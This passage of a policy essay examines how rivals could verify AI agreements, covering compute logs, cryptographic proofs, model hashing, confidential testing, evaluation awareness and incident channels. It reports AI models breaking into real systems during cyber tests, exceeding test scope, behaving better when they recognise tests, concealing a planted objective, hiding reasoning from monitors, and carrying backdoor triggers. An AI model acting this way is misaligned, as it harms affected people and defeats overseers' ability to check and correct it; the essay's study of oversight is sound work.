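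A host could also join pieces of different training runs and present them as a single run. If the log has 10,000 segments and only the one containing the join is false, inspectors who check 300 segments at random have a 3% chance of finding it. They would need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment.

Inspectors could also require the host to use the training data in a random order, and could check that each saved copy of the model has memorised the data most recently used to train it. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A fixed random order also does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

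Sampling the logs cannot detect chips that were never declared. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, hides another 10,000 and keeps perfect records for the declared ones. None of the logged segments is false, so inspectors would find no false ones whether they checked 300 or a million. The state could run the hidden chips for months, which would count as large-scale AI development by the standard Baker and colleagues use.

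Iraq's undeclared sites escaped nuclear accounting in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their gateway. A cheater will exploit the weakest part of the system, so better sampling helps little if the inventory is unreliable.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know about chips that aren't connected to a tap. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

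Baker and colleagues suggest that the host regularly send employees to a nearby office that the rival has secured. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a whistleblower does not stand out. Inspectors would show employees the declarations about their own work and ask whether the declarations are true. To protect trade secrets, the two governments would agree beforehand on which questions inspectors may ask. Rewards and offers of asylum might encourage people to speak.

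Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the most readily available methods, because they need no new technology. But a state can weaken them by giving secret work to a small, loyal group and watching its members closely. Experience with company whistleblowers may not apply to states, since someone who exposes a secret government project risks much more than a job. Developers may also need fewer people as AI does more of the research, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

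### What a cryptographic proof can establish

A host could use a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that physicists adapted for checking warheads, to show that a stated program produced a stated result without revealing the data the program used. The rival would check the proof mathematically, so it would not need a sealed room or a trusted chip.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its data. That is correct for small computations, but proving large ones takes too much computing. *Verde* (2025) reports that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. For a model with 125 million weights, tiny by current standards, proving one training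 step takes about 15 minutes, and training requires a huge number of steps.

Proofs are more practical for a sample of a model's answers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 300 proofs would take one chip about 67 hours. A government could easily afford this for a model of that size, though leading models are much larger.

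The existing systems have technical limits too. Most reveal the model's general structure, and they use whole-number arithmetic that only approximates what the chips calculated. Cankaya describes an exact proof as an open problem.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation that the host submitted. It could show that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that the data was what the host said it was, that the model was safe, or that the host wasn't running a second model on other chips.

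### Is the tested model the one in use?

Inspectors can use a hash to identify a model as well as network data. If a developer registers the hash of its weights before testing, any file it substitutes later will have a different hash. Hashing takes little computation and is one of the few exact measurements available to inspectors.

The fingerprint identifies the file but does not show how the model behaves. The same weights may produce different behavior with other instructions or tools, so Cankaya also proposes that developers register the software around the model. Even the smallest change to the weights produces an entirely new fingerprint, so inspectors cannot use it to tell a routine update from a dangerous one. The parties would have to agree on which updates need new tests.

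Inspectors then have to check that the registered model is the one answering users. They could sample real requests from the network records, run them through the registered model and compare its answers with the originals. Posing as customers would not be enough, because the developer might recognise the test questions, and the inspectors would never see models used only internally. They would also have to examine the software for hidden code that sent safety questions to a better-behaved model.

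Chips might provide the evidence directly through *attestation*, a statement that hardware signs with a secret key to confirm what it is or what it ran. For example, a chip could certify that an answer came from a model with a certain hash. Some AI chips already have the basic features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these features could withstand attacks by a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections several times. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these protections.

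A rival would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, which would be difficult for China if the chip were American. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

None of these methods reliably covers small-scale use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a stolen or secretly copied model can run on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest guarding the data centre so that the model's weights never leave it.

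### Testing a model without stealing it

A developer will not hand its weights to a rival for testing, and the rival will not reveal all its test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. A secure testing facility would have to protect both the weights and the questions.

The host would load the model, and computers in the room would confirm that its hash matched the registered one. The rival would load its encrypted questions, and only a result of an agreed kind, such as pass or fail, would come out. Cankaya proposes three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the rival and one by a third party. All three would have to agree before any result left the room.

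A rival could not practically steal a model through such short test results. A thousand pass-or-fail answers carry at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. But a few bits could reveal a smaller secret. The rival's computers might also leak a bit through a deliberate error, so the parties would need to agree on how many errors to tolerate before investigating.

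Fixed tests are the easiest to keep secret, but they cannot follow up on a suspicious answer. Human inspectors can follow up, but they will remember what they see. An AI inspector could also follow up, and its memory could be erased afterwards. Cankaya mentions a design in which an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Instructions hidden in the files could still fool such an auditor, and both governments would have to trust it.

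Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into existing chips. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot is little evidence of how well those features would resist a hostile state. Even with better security, inspectors at a facility could confirm only how a particular model answered particular questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, so inspectors might run an agreed test perfectly and still miss the behaviour that mattered.

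## Why is alignment harder to verify than a count of missiles?

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a lawful SS-25 because the SS-20's second stage was 20 centimetres shorter. Both governments accepted that measurement, and a missile that passed inspection did not change afterwards. There is no comparable measurement for an alignment claim. Inspectors can test a model in only a tiny share of the situations it will face, and its owner can alter it after the inspection.

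### No agreed unit

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. From each argument separately, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". An inspector could confirm that the tests took place, but would still have to judge whether the arguments together justify "very unlikely".

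Even friendly reviewers disagree about such judgements. In May, METR (2026), an American non-profit that assesses AI risks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

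Rival governments would also disagree about what a model should value. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while a 2025 American executive order directs federal agencies to buy ideologically neutral models. Even a proven alignment claim might not reassure a rival. Beijing would call a Chinese military model aligned if it reliably did what Chinese commanders intended, but that reliability might make Washington fear it more.

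The two governments might still agree on narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Why rivals might both want it | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops when its authorised operators tell it to | Neither side wants a powerful system that nobody controls | It may obey in tests but not in a crisis |
| The model has no hidden loyalty | Each side worries about whom a foreign model really serves | The loyalty may appear only after a secret signal |
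| The model refuses to help break the agreement | Each side would find it harder to cheat using AI | The owner could retrain a copy that does help |

Scher and Thiergart suggest the third claim. They think developers could probably build such behaviour into current systems after a few years of research, but that doing so may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Narrowing a claim removes much of the dispute about values, but verifiers still need to predict what a model will do in new situations.

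Governments would also have to choose a test that measures what worries them. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove a model scored below an agreed limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the limit made anyone safer.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose inspectors give a model 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the ways people use it, and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when:

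*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

If inspectors run 10,000 tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. But if people use the model a billion times, that limit still allows 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but inspectors cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

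The same arithmetic applies to random checks of a data centre's records, but a small remaining error matters less there than in checks of a model's alignment. A state that hides 1% of its computation gains only a little, just as one hidden missile barely changes the balance between two large arsenals, whereas a single failure by a powerful model could do serious harm.

Inspectors are more likely to find failures if they test the most dangerous situations instead of typical ones, but the results will not show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

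Anthropic's search of its own records shows how rare a serious failure can be. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed one set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering records to share with METR.

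Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Anthropic could find them because it held the full records and knew what to look for. A rival would probably have only a sample. If each incident had appeared in one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of including any of them.

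Other conditions can make failures common. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

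AISI's result and Anthropic's search cover different models and kinds of behaviour, so their rates are not directly comparable. But they show why a model has no single failure rate. The rate depends on the task, tools and safeguards, and the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies only to uses that resemble the tests.

Random tests are almost useless against deliberate sabotage. Suppose someone trains a model to switch its loyalty when it reads a secret phrase of six words, each chosen at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10^24 possible phrases, so inspectors would have practically no chance of finding the right one, even with billions of tests.

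### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic checked whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. The team altered the model's internal activity to suppress signs of this recognition, and the model then misbehaved more often. The 0% rate had therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

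Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests and looked for signs that recognising a test had affected a specific choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), reports these figures and mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

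The effect on the earlier calculation depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose it recognises a roughly random 43% of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Inspectors would learn only from the other 5,700, and the upper limit would rise modestly, from 3 to about 5 in 10,000. They would lose much more if the model recognised nearly all the tests about, say, escaping human control, because they would then know almost nothing about the behaviour that worried them most.

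Cooperating experts can disagree about what good results mean. Anthropic and AISI both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree on whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they could tell they were being tested. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have even less reason to accept each other's explanation.

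Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by replaying requests from real users. They can also compare how a model behaves when it appears to recognise a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. A model that acts the same way in both cases would deserve more trust, even if it was good at spotting tests.

This consistency also matters outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that behaves badly only in supposed simulations can therefore still cause real damage.

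### Looking for hidden goals

Inspectors would need fewer tests if they could identify a model's goals from its internal workings. Researchers can measure how well this works by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give answers that it predicted its training software would score highly, even when users would not want those answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

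Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. The agents solved it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. They used 2025 models, so current models might do better.

The results show that auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal, but the successful teams had access that a developer would be very reluctant to give a rival. The experiment also involved only one goal, which researchers had planted for others to find, so it cannot show how often auditors would find a goal that arose by accident or one that a government had spent months hiding.

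Inspectors could also read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a problem, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspectors will therefore depend more on tools that examine a model's internal activity.

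Those tools are still incomplete. Lindsey's team once focused on the long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. Over the past year it has shifted to problems it can help with sooner, such as catching misaligned behaviour that isn't described in a model's output and tracing its causes. This work is useful to a developer, but it is far from a complete account of a model's goals that two rivals could check.

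Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So inspectors cannot assume that a model that accepts shutdown in an office task would also accept it while running a military network, and even an honest developer with full access to its own model may not know whether it would.

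### After the inspectors leave

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles in front of inspectors, so nobody could use them again. After an AI model passes an inspection, its owner can still easily retrain it, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and can make any number of copies before doing so.

Comparing fingerprints of the weights would not reveal every such change. A developer can connect a model to the internet and switch off its safeguards, the conditions in AISI's test, without changing the weights.

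For many agreements, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart consider this critical, but difficult because inspectors must first know where all the copies are. Guarding the weights inside one data centre would help only if the security was in place before anyone made a secret copy.

The parties could agree to test every update. Automated tests might take hours, but expert reviews take much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's claims about the models it had on 15 July. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

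If METR was right, the public learned of a possible warning nearly four months late. A week after the review came out, cheema was already analysing test results for a newer model, Mythos 5.2.

### Evidence that developers withhold

A second METR study from the same day shows how secrecy can limit verification even when no hostile state is involved. Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR interviewed staff and received data on training, computing power, unreleased models and forecasts.

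METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them, but readers could not check most of that evidence.

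A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Coe and Vaynman describe hostile states facing the same trade-off. In this case, it arose between an American company and a friendly country's parliament, and the evidence came from a reviewer the company had chosen to admit. Anthropic would have much more reason to withhold such evidence from Chinese inspectors, who might pass it to Chinese developers.

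METR was studying the speed of research, not alignment, and developers may find evidence about misalignment easier to share. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies withheld nothing from publication that was important to its conclusions.

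Anthropic also let METR staff review the misalignment section of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that the company could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. But the review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

These studies show that developers can give a trusted outsider substantial access. A rival, however, would want to choose its own inspectors and could hardly accept a veto over what they reported. Even full access might not be conclusive, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

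A government has more power over companies at home than over a rival state. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims, as the Carnegie Endowment explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026). California can enforce that law in court, but no court could make the American or Chinese government open a secret military model to the other.

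### Are the problems insurmountable?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look much like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software. A rival would need to study a system's inner workings to tell them apart. Because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things, even a limited inspection could reveal secrets about other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after governments understand better what AI can do.

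The prediction is strongest for agreements that allow civilian AI but restrict military AI. Governments could avoid having to tell the two apart by applying the same rule to all large training runs, whatever their purpose, much as Acheson's advisers wanted to do with uranium mines.

Large-scale computing is also much easier to observe than software. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check rules on it. They find a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identify, although engineers have yet to build much of the equipment. If those methods work, inspectors could check a limit on large training runs without seeing a developer's code, so "insurmountable" is too strong a word for such agreements.

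But this answer applies only to claims about computing. Even perfect compute records would not show whether a model had a hidden loyalty, whether it would accept shutdown during a war, or whether someone had later retrained a stolen copy on a few dozen undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this gap. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow a dangerous model only if its developer could make an approved *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. They focus on limits on computing instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how such an agreement would work.

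Vaynman and Volpe propose a different approach, in which governments regulate what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. A rival could look for the effects of a forbidden action, such as an attack on a power grid, without inspecting the model that carried it out. They acknowledge that governments could respond only after the damage was done, and governments might not learn about it quickly. For example, the fourth break-in that Anthropic discovered in its own records in August 2026 had happened in January.

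## Which past designs could carry over to AI agreements?

Governments could reuse parts of several past arrangements to check an alignment claim, though they could not copy any one of them whole. The United States and China have started with the least intrusive part, an exchange of information.

### Warnings about incidents

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working contacts could keep problems from escalating.

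In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the talks and the channel as confidence-building measures. Both are voluntary, and neither limits what a country may build or includes verification or enforcement. They could still help keep an accident from starting a conflict. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, much as Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A quick warning could help Beijing decide whether it was under attack.

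The two governments still had to decide what counted as an incident. Before the November talks, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also wanted a common definition of a major risk. As late as 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

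On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Bessent then announced a new understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the understanding did not cover what to report through the channel.

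The channel has the same weakness as the annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each side decides what to report, and the other cannot check. If Washington receives no report, it cannot tell whether Chinese developers had no incidents, hid one or failed to notice one. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own incidents.

Follow-up questions would help, as they did when NASA asked about the Soyuz 11 accident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that the two countries consult each other after an incident and review it, with engineers and company representatives taking part. The format comes from an existing channel in which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea.

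### Testing together before a treaty

Panda and McKeon want experts to prepare verification methods now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. They think AI researchers should talk more with people who have worked on nuclear verification, because good technical work can still fail when diplomats try to turn it into an agreement.

Seismologists took two decades to prepare the nuclear test ban, which is too slow for AI. Daley suggests short, repeated trials that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Testers would measure what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree beforehand on what a cheater might be able to do, disclose their funding and have others repeat the work. Opponents of a treaty would then find it harder to invent new technical doubts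 each time agreement came close.

Chinese and Western researchers have already done some groundwork together. In their November paper, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad aims into claims that a rival could check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by these names, staff interviews would count as oversight, cryptography as proof, and network taps as infrastructure. They present the three approaches as complementary, and the technical evidence supports that. For example, an employee might reveal an undeclared data centre, which a cryptographic proof cannot do.

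Joint research could also help a rival build better AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would make a military model more useful too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research topics by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

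The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) recommends sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. A government could explain how it scores such a test while keeping the questions secret. Carnegie notes that research on the safety of advanced AI is newer in China, so the United States might at first give more than it received. The visits to Russian and Western biological sites showed that unequal exchanges are hard to sustain.

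In November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to reduce the risk of AI escaping control. Such rules could also block safety research, depending on how officials write them.

Joint tests would be especially valuable for alignment because researchers would first have to agree on what to measure, which the Apollo and Soyuz engineers did not have to do.

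### An international inspectorate

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" generally describe a body that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Some would have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

A more ambitious design would confine the most advanced AI research to one secure international laboratory and ban it everywhere else. This resembles the 1946 American plan for an authority that would own the world's uranium, and it has a similar drawback. The leading countries would have to give up their own programmes and trust the shared one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research.

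Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organisation instead of expanding the IAEA's duties. Their design relies on constant remote monitoring, with inspections as a backup.

| | "IAEA for AI" proposals | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The IAEA | The chemical weapons inspectorate, combined with the nuclear test-ban monitoring network |
| **Everyday work** | Setting standards and checking compliance, in some versions by tracking chips | Watching power-grid data, chip exports, cloud use and data that developers volunteer |
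| **What starts an inspection** | Varies by proposal | A routine schedule, a member's request or an automatic alarm about unusual computing |

An automatic alarm would start an inspection without one government having to accuse another, which would avoid one reason challenge inspections have gone unused. But somebody would have to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. If a monitoring network checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise one false alarm a day on average. Governments would probably argue about the alarm's threshold instead of an accusation, and a host could still refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did.

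Andersson Sundén and colleagues see other difficulties in staffing an AI inspectorate and keeping its methods current. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses experienced staff because it limits them to seven years of service. Its procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but AI inspectors would need to keep revising their methods because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

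Higher pay and majority votes on technical rules could ease these problems, but dual use would remain a problem. A chemical inspector can test for sarin, which has no civilian use. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. To check an alignment claim, the inspector would also have to judge how the model might use that capability.

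Some of the IAEA's methods could work without a new agency. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 IAEA methods with possible AI versions and discussed three in detail. A public database of research papers, patents, company announcements and chip shipments rated highest for feasibility, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports from developers rated in the middle. A full hardware inventory for each data centre rated low because it needs an authority that can demand it. The database is also the easiest to evade, since anyone running a secret project would try to leave no public trace.

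Any inspectorate would depend on powerful governments to act on its findings. Wasil draws this lesson from Iran and Syria, but argues that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to control advanced systems, which might take decades.

### Separating the answer from the secret

Shrouds let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Daley wants a similar separation in AI monitoring and calls it *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up. The host should be able to verify what the rival collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they see.

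Secrets are harder to protect when verifying a data centre than a warhead because monitors would watch the data centre continuously. A single "pass" result from a warhead detector reveals little, but a year of reports from a data centre could show how often a developer starts new experiments and how often its chips fail, even if each report looked harmless. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring information and published papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also store the data and analyse it later with better tools.

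Daley warns that these fears can reinforce themselves. A host that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the host is complying. Better software lets the rival detect more violations from the same data, but it also exposes more secrets, so the host restricts access again. Opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require still more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

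Less frequent reports would reveal less about a host's work, but they would also delay warning of a violation. If a host reported its total computation once a month instead of every hour, a rival would learn little about individual experiments. A forbidden training run could also continue for up to a month before it showed in the total.

Daley proposes having testers measure how much information leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines data from several sources, and limiting how long monitors keep records. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks. Daley concedes that it is conjecture whether this would work for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. Some leakage is unavoidable, so the aim is to slow the cycle.

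Filtering works best for questions with short answers, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. It works less well for checking alignment, because evidence about a model's goals may be as ambiguous as the evidence METR reviewed at Anthropic. A device that showed only a pass or a fail would hide the details reviewers need to choose between interpretations.

### Rules on conduct

As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do with AI. Such rules let states respond only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this risk may be tolerable because the rules avoid much of the need for intrusive inspection. That is reasonable for harms a country can survive and respond to, but the rules are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

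Such a rule also needs an effect that outsiders can see. The American promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests meets this condition because radar can track the debris from a test. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI does not meet it, because other countries can detect a missile launch but cannot see whether an officer chose the target or spent two seconds approving a machine's choice. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Signed records of each decision might provide evidence, but they would also show a rival how the country's forces make decisions.

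Violations of a ban on AI attacks against power grids would be easier to detect, though victims would still have to work out who was responsible. In November Bessent complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A rule on conduct would need to settle whether Beijing is responsible for what others do with a model released by a Chinese company.

A threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that a misaligned model launches without any government's decision, but it could give governments a reason to take more care. Governments could also promise to stop any model that escaped control and to report it through the incident channel.

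### Critics of the comparison

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Panda and Chris LaRoche criticise the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon also call the analogy "troubled", but they consider verification one of the areas where it offers useful guidance.

The political differences between nuclear weapons and AI are large. Wasil notes that the bombing of Japan had made the nuclear danger obvious before governments created the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. Daley borrows methods from arms control but not its strategic logic. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A country that expected a lasting monopoly on the most advanced AI would have no comparable reason for restraint.

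That expectation could rule out even an agreement that only provided warning, because warning gives the country behind time to catch up. Suppose the leading country sees a 40% chance that its lead will become permanent, values that outcome at 100 units, and expects monitoring to halve that chance. It would then lose 20 units of expected value by accepting monitoring, so it would refuse if mutual warning saved it only 10 units in emergency preparations. If it saw only a 10% chance of a permanent lead, its expected loss would be 5 units, and it would accept for the same saving.

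In May 2026 Bessent called keeping the US lead in AI "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The United States nonetheless agreed to the incident channel four months later. Daley's argument can explain both positions, since warning others about an accident does little to weaken the leader's advantage, while monitoring of its training runs could eliminate it.

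But a lead does not protect a country from its own models, or from a rival that cuts corners on safety to catch up, so even a confident leader has a reason to care whether its rival's models are safe. It could share safety tests with the rival to reduce that danger, but would have much less reason to let the rival inspect its laboratories.
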